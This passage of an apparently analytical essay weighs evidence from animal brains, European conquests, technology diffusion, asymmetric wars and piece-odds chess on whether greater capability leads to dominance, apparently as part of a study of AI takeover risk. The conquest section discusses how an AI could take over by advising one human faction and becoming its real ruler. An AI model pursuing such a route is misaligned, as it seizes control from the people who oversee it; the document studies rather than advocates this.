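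Species with larger brains relative to their body size had higher odds of success, but absolute brain mass made no difference. The log-odds of success rose by an estimated 1.94 (standard error 0.64) for each unit of log brain mass. Doubling a species' brain mass without changing its body size would therefore multiply its odds of success by about 1.8 if the logarithms are base 10, or 3.8 if they are natural. This would raise the average success rate of 77% to roughly 86% or 93%, respectively.

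This pattern could also arise if people released the brainier species in larger groups or in easier places, or because closely related species are not independent tests. Sol and colleagues allowed for all of this, and the estimate rose from 1.45 to 1.94. But the number of animals released was an even more reliable predictor than brain size. A large founding group is less likely to die out through bad luck, however clever its members are.

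Sol and other co-authors had found the same pattern in birds in 2005, using 645 releases of 195 species. The successful birds also tended to invent new behaviour more often. *Smart Moves* reports the pattern in amphibians and reptiles everywhere except Australasia, where species with smaller brains did better. Food there may be too scarce to support a large brain.

The pattern does not hold for fish. In John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced species, fecundity and parental investment mattered but brain size did not, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. Large brains also did not help birds reach oceanic islands on their own. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reports that the common colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as crows and parrots, and that island birds mostly evolved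 their larger brains after they arrived.

### Variable climates

Fristoe and colleagues studied how established populations of 126 North American land bird species respond to variable conditions. They used the counts that volunteers make along fixed roadside routes each year to estimate how much each population fluctuated, after allowing for long-term trends and for birds that the volunteers missed. As the hypothesis predicts, small-brained species fluctuated more where the climate was more variable, while large-brained species stayed fairly steady everywhere. But the whole model, which also included migration, lifespan and other traits, explained only about 22% of the differences in stability between species, so brain size can account for only a modest part.

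They also reconstructed how brains and habitats had changed across the family tree of 1,288 non-migratory species. Large-brained lineages were more likely to move into variable habitats, but living in a variable habitat did not make a lineage more likely to evolve a large brain. Parrots and hornbills, for example, seem to have evolved their large brains in fairly stable climates. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) instead presents reconstructions from more than 1,200 species that are consistent with brains growing as birds moved into more seasonal regions. Under both explanations, large brains are useful in variable habitats today.

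Grouse have small brains, yet they live all year in some of the harshest habitats. Trevor Fristoe explains in WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019) that small-brained birds like these have large guts, which let them digest the fibrous food available in winter. They also raise many young each year, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad year. Large-brained birds can't easily do the same, because they tend to spend more time raising fewer offspring. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* describes the resulting split, in which some species succeed through large brains and others through small ones.

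### What a large brain costs

Species with large brains differ from other species in many ways, so comparing them cannot prove that brain size made the difference. Breeding experiments avoid this problem. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They could not weigh the brains of living fish, so they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They kept the young of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their length. By the fifth generation, the two groups differed by about 15% in relative brain size and 12% in number of neurons. Large-brained females did better on a test of number learning. However, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer offspring.

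With a 19% deficit in each generation, and if nothing else differed, large-brained guppies that started as half of a mixed population would make up only about 11% of it after ten generations. To persist in the wild, they would have to offset the loss by surviving better. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* provides some evidence that females can. Large-brained females survived predators better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to male survival.

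Biologists dispute how much cleverer the fish became. Healy and Rowe doubted that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal's team defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* later reported a test of 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size did not predict which strategies they used to learn it.

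Slow reproduction also makes large-brained mammals more vulnerable to extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 species using path analysis, a method that separates the direct effect of a trait from effects that pass through other traits. Species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and these traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Larger brains did not directly lower this risk. Among primates, species with larger brains were at greater risk even apart from the effects of slow reproduction.

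Today's threats to mammals come mostly from people, so being somewhat cleverer than other animals seems to give little protection against a far more capable species, which supports the second species argument. But *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares the mammals that died out as humans spread around the world with those that survived, and finds that the survivors had larger brains than extinct relatives of similar size. Both results could be right, because the mammals alive today all come from lineages that survived those earlier extinctions, and many of the species that a larger brain would have saved may already be gone.

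### When fixed behaviour does better

Biologists usually expect learning to evolve where conditions vary and fixed, inherited responses to evolve where they don't (Mery and Kawecki 2004, *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*). One reason is that the ability to learn has drawbacks even when an animal never uses it. In earlier work, Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies that were good at learning where to lay their eggs. Within about 20 generations the flies learned markedly better, but their larvae competed less well for food, whether or not the flies ever had to learn anything. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found a similar trade-off between learning and lifespan in *Learning Ability and Longevity*. When young, long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well than others.

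A simple calculation shows how this cost interacts with the pace of change. Suppose an animal's inherited behaviour is wrong for current conditions with probability q, and that behaving wrongly throughout would cost it a share b of its offspring. An animal that can learn starts with the same behaviour but corrects it after a time m, in conditions that last for a time d. If the ability to learn always costs a share k of its offspring, learning pays only when

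q · b · (1 − m/d) > k.

Suppose an animal loses 30% of its offspring by behaving wrongly and 5% by having the ability to learn. If it learns almost instantly, it gains from learning when its inherited behaviour is wrong more than one time in six. If learning takes half as long as the conditions last, the threshold rises to one time in three. If conditions change before the animal has finished learning, the ability never gives it a net benefit. Learning therefore works best when the world changes too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough for an individual to use what it learns.

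### Dominance without intelligence

Well over two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began using sunlight to split water, which released oxygen as waste. Water and sunlight are available almost everywhere, so they could spread very widely. Iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen for a long time, but eventually it built up in the air. Just by multiplying, cyanobacteria had made the air poisonous to many of the other microbes alive then, and organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen now live mainly in places such as deep mud and animal guts.

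Ants are a better example of dominance over other agents, because they compete directly with rivals for food and nest sites. An ant has roughly a quarter of a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. Colonies succeed by dividing the work and following simple rules. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home, and other ants follow it. Argentine ants, which people accidentally carried to California and southern Europe, have driven out many native ants there. Their neighbouring nests rarely fight, so they can build up enormous numbers.

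One could see the ant colony as the intelligent agent, much like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, since a colony can find the shorter of two routes to food even though no single ant compares them. But a colony has little flexibility, and it beats other colonies mostly through numbers and organisation.

Mammals owe their dominance partly to luck. They lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and hardly any grew larger than a badger. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* recounts Janis and Carrano's argument that dinosaurs' way of reproducing made them less prone to extinction than mammals. But 66 million years ago an asteroid struck what is now Mexico, and all the dinosaurs except birds died out. Mammals then became the dominant large land animals. Greater intelligence does not seem to be the reason, because fossil skulls from the first ten million years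 after the impact show that mammals' body size at first increased faster than their brain size.

### Which costs carry over to software

Evidence from animals supports the advantage claim, that intelligence helps when other things are equal, but mainly in new or changing surroundings. It gives little support to the tendency claim, because animals with larger brains usually have fewer young, so other things are seldom equal. Machines might do better than clever animals if they avoid that tradeoff.

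Software avoids much of it. The mammals in the extinction study were vulnerable because they bred slowly, but a copy of a clever program needs no more time to develop than a copy of a simple one. Only the original has to learn by making mistakes in training. In the calculation above, m is therefore close to zero for situations that training covered, but not for those that are new to every copy.

For AI, energy and computing hardware are the closest counterparts to the food a brain needs. Larger models generally need more computation for each answer, so a given stock of chips can run fewer copies of them, much as a large-brained guppy has fewer young. Those copies may be worth more on hard problems, but a greater number of small models may be worth more on routine ones. Developers can reduce this trade-off by training a small model to imitate a large one. Fixed behaviour still uses fewer resources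 for tasks that never change, such as running a thermostat.

As long as people own the machines, the number of copies of a program, like the number of cattle, depends mostly on how useful people find them. A clever program could therefore have billions of copies without dominating the world.

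## Did better-equipped societies prevail, and did their lead last?

In many wars and conquests, one group of people decided what happened to another, so history is better evidence about dominance over other agents than the survival of birds and guppies. But it cannot test the effects of intelligence directly. Spaniards and Aztecs, for example, had the same natural intelligence but differed in knowledge, technology and organisation. Their conflict can only help test a later step in the argument, whether capability leads to dominance. If more capable groups often failed to gain control, or soon lost it, greater intelligence would be less worrying.

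### Cortés in Mexico

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. These figures come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post by Daniel Kokotajlo that relies on Wikipedia and draws lessons for AI from three conquests.

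The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, guns and horses, which the Aztecs lacked. This equipment let small groups of Spaniards defeat much larger forces, but in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, killing many of them. The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, while smallpox spread through the region and killed people on all sides. When Cortés attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

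Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived. He learned much of what he needed through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. With her help he could find out which cities resented Aztec rule and negotiate with them. The Aztecs had no comparable source of information about Spain.

### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached Inca territory in 1532. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had killed its emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet the Spaniards because they claimed to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. Atahualpa's much larger army was nearby but didn't attack, probably because the soldiers feared for his life and were confused by the new weapons.

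Pizarro gave orders through the captive Inca emperor, Atahualpa, for months, then killed him and entered the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. Pizarro presumably knew how Cortés had used a captive emperor in Mexico, while Atahualpa had no way of hearing what had happened there.

The Incas fought better once they knew their enemy. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not control the whole region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

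### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque led Portugal's campaign to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and, like Cortés, depended on local allies. But neither plague nor civil war weakened his enemies, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. They also knew far more about Europeans than the Aztecs had. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were better, but not dramatically so.

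Albuquerque's aims were also smaller, since he wanted fortified ports rather than whole empires. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and merchants went on sending spices to Europe through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in writing that Albuquerque had completed the plan by that year. Portugal lost Hormuz to Persian and English forces in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641, but it kept Goa until 1961.

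### Why such small forces won

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better, it knows little about the place, and its members are fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, so he thinks equipment cannot be the whole explanation. He guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned in earlier conquests.

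He infers that an AI system would not need godlike technology to take over. For example, it might advise one human faction, help that faction defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler.

A commenter objected that disease mattered far more than cunning or weapons. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas. The commenter attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases, which Americans lacked. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Albuquerque's victories show that Europeans could win without help from disease, but he captured ports, and no European conquered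 a major Asian empire in his century.

The historian Matthew Restall gives the conquistadors less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he attributes their success mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He argues that taking a ruler hostage was standard Spanish practice rather than a stroke of genius. The Tlaxcalans also had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, so they and Cortés were using each other. Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning comes from the Spaniards themselves, who wanted to look good. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that their accounts presented the conquest as a just war.

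J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military advantage in Asia or Africa before the industrial age. In his view, they kept their outposts by deferring to powerful rulers and working with local partners. They also wanted control of the sea, which the rulers of large land empires cared about much less.

Plenty of attempts at conquest failed, though Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes from among many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men. Only four of those who marched inland made it back to Spanish territory. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Neither Florida nor Mapuche territory had an emperor to capture or a capital to seize. Cortés and Pizarro attacked centralised empires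 with many discontented subjects, where an invader could take over an existing system of government.

Kokotajlo is right that starting with few resources does not rule out a takeover. But Cortés's army consisted mostly of allies who chose to join him, and an AI system with few resources of its own would need people to make a similar choice.

### Why Europeans had better guns

Gunpowder came from China, so it is surprising that Europeans ended up with the best guns. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains this with a model of war as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost b to take part and then chooses how much military effort to make, at a cost of c₁ per unit for one ruler and c₂ for the other. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If both compete,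 the total effort is

P / (c₁ + c₂).

If the second ruler has the higher costs, he will compete only when

P ≥ b · (1 + c₂/c₁)².

In Hoffman's model, two rulers with equal costs both fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If the second ruler's costs are three times the first's, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost, or the second ruler gives up without a fight. Hoffman assumes that rulers improve their weapons by using them, so weapons improve fastest when evenly matched rulers keep fighting over valuable prizes. Western Europe had many such rulers, who also copied one another's guns. China was usually a single large state whose main enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were less useful.

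Sharman doubts that better guns explain much about Europe's early expansion, because the forces sent overseas were tiny and rarely fought as armies did in Europe. If Hoffman is right that rivals make a ruler improve, a ruler who becomes dominant loses that pressure, and his lead may stop growing.

### Steam power and industrial weapons

Europe's advantage grew much larger in the nineteenth century. Sailing warships could control a coast, but they had trouble moving upriver. In 1842, late in the First Opium War, British steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze. The fleet blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and China's government soon agreed to British terms.

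Factories with steam engines made iron, rifles and ammunition cheaply and in huge quantities. Railways moved troops inland, commanders used the telegraph to coordinate them, and quinine protected them from malaria. These let Europeans hold the interiors of continents where they had previously held only ports. By Hoffman's count, they had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914.

One side sometimes had far better weapons than the other. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed thousands of men and lost a few dozen. But two years earlier, an Ethiopian army had defeated Italy at Adwa with modern rifles and artillery. Ethiopia could not have made these weapons but had bought many of them from Europeans, and it stayed independent for another forty years.

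### How Japan caught up

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States sailed steam warships into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no navy that could stop him. Over the next few years the Japanese government signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the government in the name of the Emperor Meiji, and the new leaders set out to learn what had made the foreigners strong. Some of the most senior leaders spent almost two years touring America and Europe. The government hired foreign engineers, officers and teachers, then replaced them with Japanese who had learned the work. It also abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a national land tax.

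Japan bought its first modern warships abroad and learned to make them later. In 1905 its navy used British-built battleships to destroy a Russian fleet at Tsushima, and by 1910 a Japanese shipyard had completed a battleship of its own. Japan had closed most of the military gap in about half a century. By then it also had colonies in Taiwan and Korea.

Access to foreign technology doesn't fully explain Japan's success. China also bought modern ships and built arsenals from the 1860s, but Japan defeated it in 1895. Japan's leaders had changed the tax system, the army and the schools as well as the weapons. They were also lucky, because no foreign power occupied the country and Western states were willing to sell to it and train its people. The Aztecs had only two years between the Spanish landing and their defeat, and no one to supply them with European weapons.

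### Does an early lead last?

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, tested whether technological leads last for centuries. For more than a hundred present-day countries, they recorded how people farmed around 1500, before European colonisation, and which of 24 other technologies those people used, such as steel, paper, firearms and ocean-going ships. They combined these records into an index from 0 to 1 and compared it with income per person in 2002.

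The technology that people used in a place in 1500 explains only 18% of the differences in income today (on a logarithmic scale). The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fit the pattern especially badly, because they scored very low on technology in 1500 and are now among the richest countries. So Comin and colleagues also gave each country the average score of the places where its people's ancestors had lived in 1500, which explained 50% of the differences. A country at the top of this ancestral index is predicted to have about 26 times the income of one at the bottom. The lead therefore lasted among the descendants of the people who had it, many of whom had moved to other people's land.

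The 26-fold difference shrinks to between 6-fold and 13-fold once the calculation allows for geography, such as distance from the equator. Comin and colleagues also warn that past technology may not have caused present income, since some other factor could have favoured the same peoples throughout. Income is also only a rough guide to dominance, since a country can be very rich without ruling others, as Switzerland is.

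Among the most advanced regions, the lead changed hands:

| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The scores for 1500 use a longer list of technologies, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. They also measure which technologies people used, not which they invented. *Another, Simpler Look*, which covers up to ten thousand years, also finds that the ranking of regions stayed fairly stable only for limited periods. This gives some support to the tendency claim, but only over centuries, and doesn't support the idea that whoever leads first will lead forever.

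### Technology now spreads faster

A lead lasts longer if others are slow to adopt the technology behind it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies. Their average lags include:

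- steam and motor ships, 119 years
- railway freight, 75 years
- telephones, 51 years
- personal computers, 14 years
- the internet, 6 years
- 4G mobile networks, 2 years

The long lags for steamships and railways help explain why industrial countries kept their lead for most of the nineteenth century. The shortest lags are less reliable. Phone companies introduced 4G in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no measured lag for 4G could exceed 14 years. Fink and colleagues found only 57% of all the estimates plausible and precise enough to use.

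Countries can also adopt a technology early but not use it widely. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks are an exception, since developing economies use 4G more intensively than advanced ones.

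A society can also use a technology without being able to make it. A country where smartphones are common may be unable to produce the chips inside them, and a supplier can refuse to sell it more. Japan's navy depended on British shipyards being willing to supply its battleships until Japan could build its own.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, and the war had done little damage to its territory. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and communist forces won most of China.

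At first the United States had few atomic bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. Bombing Soviet cities could have killed huge numbers of people but might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States would also have needed an enormous army to occupy and govern the Soviet Union.

American leaders did not try to conquer the world either. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 the American government instead offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected its conditions.

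The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. Spies had passed on the American plutonium design, which Soviet scientists copied closely. Weeks earlier, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. So even if American leaders had wanted to exploit their monopoly, they would have thought they had several more years to do it.

The monopoly shows that a large lead does not automatically turn into control. It is weaker evidence of whether a more ruthless government could have taken control, because the United States never tried.

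### How often weaker sides win wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's score before comparing the two, because powerful states have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and its chances improved over time. This figure somewhat overstates the weaker side's success, because he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

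He attributes the results to how the two sides' strategies interact. In a direct approach, a side tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. In an indirect approach, it tries to break the enemy's will, for example by guerrilla warfare or by brutality against civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave people in the stronger country more time to turn against the war.

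In Vietnam, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam by this measure. American troops won most of the large battles, so North Vietnam put more of its effort into guerrilla warfare in the South. The United States withdrew in 1973 without achieving its main aim.

However, strategy can't explain most of the upsets. The two sides used opposite approaches in only about 13% of the wars. By Arreguín-Toft's percentages, roughly seven in ten victories by the weaker side came in wars where both sides used the same approach, which should have favoured the strong. Andrew Mack earlier argued that strong states lose because their survival is not at stake, so they care less about winning. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake, as the United States did in Vietnam.

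The overall record probably makes strength look less useful than it is, because it leaves out societies that gave in without a war. When the weaker side won, it was usually by persuading the stronger one to leave. North Vietnam, for example, never gained control over the United States. Guerrilla warfare is much less effective against an attacker who shows no restraint. Russia won its war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down the forests of Chechnya, where the fighters hid.

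### When a lead became lasting control

A lead in technology was most likely to become lasting control under four conditions:

- **The other side could not copy or buy the technology in time.** The Aztecs could not get guns, but Ethiopia and Japan could buy them. The Soviet Union needed only four years to end the American nuclear monopoly.
- **The leader could govern people as well as defeat them.** Cortés and Pizarro took over empires that already collected tribute, and industrial Europe had railways and telegraphs. Atomic bombs would have been little help in running a country.
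- **The leader could keep control cheaply.** Spain relied on local allies and rulers. In North America and Australia, settlers came to outnumber the original inhabitants, many of whom had died of disease.
- **The leader continued to want control.** Britain and France still had far better weapons than their African colonies in the 1950s, but they gave up most of them within about fifteen years, as resistance grew and empire lost support at home.

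Rivalry among the strong also mattered, because a weaker state could sometimes find a powerful ally.

Even when control lasted, the government that first gained it did not always keep it. Spain lost Mexico and Peru in the 1820s, largely to rebels led by descendants of Spanish settlers. In both countries power passed mainly to those descendants, not to the peoples Cortés and Pizarro had conquered.

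## How large a material disadvantage can better play overcome?

Cortés had steel weapons, an interpreter, tens of thousands of allies and the help of smallpox, so nobody can say how much of his success came from skill. Chess allows a cleaner test. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without one of their own pieces. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any human, now give odds to masters. Because chess ratings measure skill well, the results show roughly how much missing material better play can overcome.

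### How chess players measure skill

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A is 400 points ahead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An international master typically has a rating of about 2400, a grandmaster 2500 or more, and the best humans a little over 2800.

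A player's performance rating is the rating at which their actual score would have been expected. When an engine gives odds by starting without a piece, its performance rating is the rating a human would need for an expected score of 50% against it.

### Thirty-one games without a rook

Volunteers develop the free chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), and some of them have adapted it to play with missing pieces. On 29 November 2025 it played 19 people at a chess club in Jerusalem. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

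Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela started 31 of the games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Most chess players had long assumed that a master with an extra rook would win a slow game against any engine.

The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. Every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, based on comparing their moves with an engine's, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious human error made the game close.

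With so few games, luck could easily move the performance rating by 100 points. The figure may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who received a rook were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often underrated.

### How much thinking time helps humans

Leela has done much better at rook odds in blitz, where the human usually has three minutes plus two seconds per move. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, which is 588 points above its rating in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so Leela Chess Zero attributes the gap of about 600 points to the humans having more time to think in Jerusalem. By the Elo formula, a 600-point gain would raise a player's expected score from 50% to 97%.

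The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500 points. Extra time may matter more in odds games because Leela wins through complications that a master can often work out given enough time.

The two sets of opponents were very different, however, and Leela tends to get higher performance ratings against stronger players. It often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Against the titled players in Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417, and using that figure shrinks the gap to about 490 points. Either way, time to think is worth more to a human than many differences in talent. (Outside games, faster thinking also has to wait for the world to respond.)

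### Queen odds and the 2026 challenges

The queen is the most valuable piece in chess, and most players would resign if they lost it for nothing. Yet by December 2025, a human had to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against the engine Leela playing without its queen.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, drew a match of bullet, the fastest form of chess, against the chess engine Leela, which started without its queen. In blitz, he lost 13 of 16 games when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela bots, noted that other top-50 players had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games. When Leela started without a rook, Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

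In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won by 20 to 14. Kaufman next announced a similar challenge in which Leela would start without either knight.

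In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that people blunder too easily in blitz for the results to prove anything, and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman agreed that the bot's performance rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

These results don't give a single exchange rate between skill and material. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4.6 and a queen at 9, and estimates that each point given up lowers Leela's strength by about 70 Elo. On those figures, giving up a rook instead of a knight should lower it by about another 110 Elo. But the estimates from Jerusalem put a fair opponent in slow chess at about 2600 for knight odds and 2400 for rook odds, a difference of 200.

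An extra piece is also worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman has estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo at international master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably lose a piece by accident. If the same is true outside chess, the value of humans' advantage in resources over a machine would depend on how competently they used those resources.

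### Who chooses to play

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games from the chess site Lichess, suggests that statistics from the bots' mostly casual games make Leela look too strong. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a harder setting, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many people also copy Leela's fast pace although they have plenty of time. A commenter added that players may resign early because nothing is at stake. The analyst guessed that these effects inflate Leela's ratings by a couple of hundred points.

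These objections apply less to the prize games, but looking only at the winner creates the opposite bias, because many people tried, some repeatedly, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

### Why Stockfish lost to an amateur

In 2023 an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played ten games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which started each game without its queen. The amateur won nine. When Stockfish started without a rook instead, the same person lost about 20 games before drawing one, then took roughly 30 more to win one.

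Leela's later results greatly weaken the conclusion, which some people drew from the queen-odds result, that a modest advantage in resources beats even superhuman intelligence. The people who can beat Leela at this handicap are rated well over 1,000 points higher than those who can beat the earlier engine. The amateur may have had more time than a blitz player, but extra time is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

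Stockfish normally chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. If it has no queen, almost every move loses against the best reply, so it has little reason to prefer one that sets a difficult trap. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, which cannot be exploited but only breaks even against someone who always throws rock. Throwing paper against that player wins every time, until they notice and switch to scissors.

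Leela's developers therefore trained a network on games against an engine that imitates strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network, starting each game without one of its knights, scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. The best earlier result against grandmasters under such conditions was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by the engine Komodo Dragon.

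The training also solved a simpler problem, which was that ordinary networks had little experience of positions with pieces missing at the start. When Leela lacked a bishop, it sometimes played as if the bishop were still there. So we can't tell how much of the improvement came from modelling humans and how much from practice with unusual positions.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, provides better evidence about the model of the opponent, because he compared two ways of searching. An engine like Leela explores a tree of possible moves, and the more positions (or "nodes") it examines, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Joshi's version stops updating its prediction of each reply after a limited amount of search, so plausible human mistakes remain in the calculation. It continues to search for its own best moves. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the two versions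 won the following shares of games:

| Nodes searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation kept improving the engine's play when it used Joshi's method, but with ordinary search it eventually made the play worse, because the engine planned for replies that its opponent would not find. Adding Joshi's method to the Leela bots raised their online rating against humans by about 150 points.

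An agent at a disadvantage may therefore gain more from understanding its opponent than from calculating further. Leela's developers could gain that understanding because people have recorded huge numbers of chess games. An AI system in a new kind of conflict might have much less to learn from, although current systems have been trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave.

### Why the side with more should simplify

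The amateur beat Stockfish by exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual piece values, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the amateur began with 30% more material. If both sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50%. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 against any opponent.

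Exchanges also leave fewer pieces to set traps with, so Leela avoids them, sometimes with moves that would be mistakes against a perfect player. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

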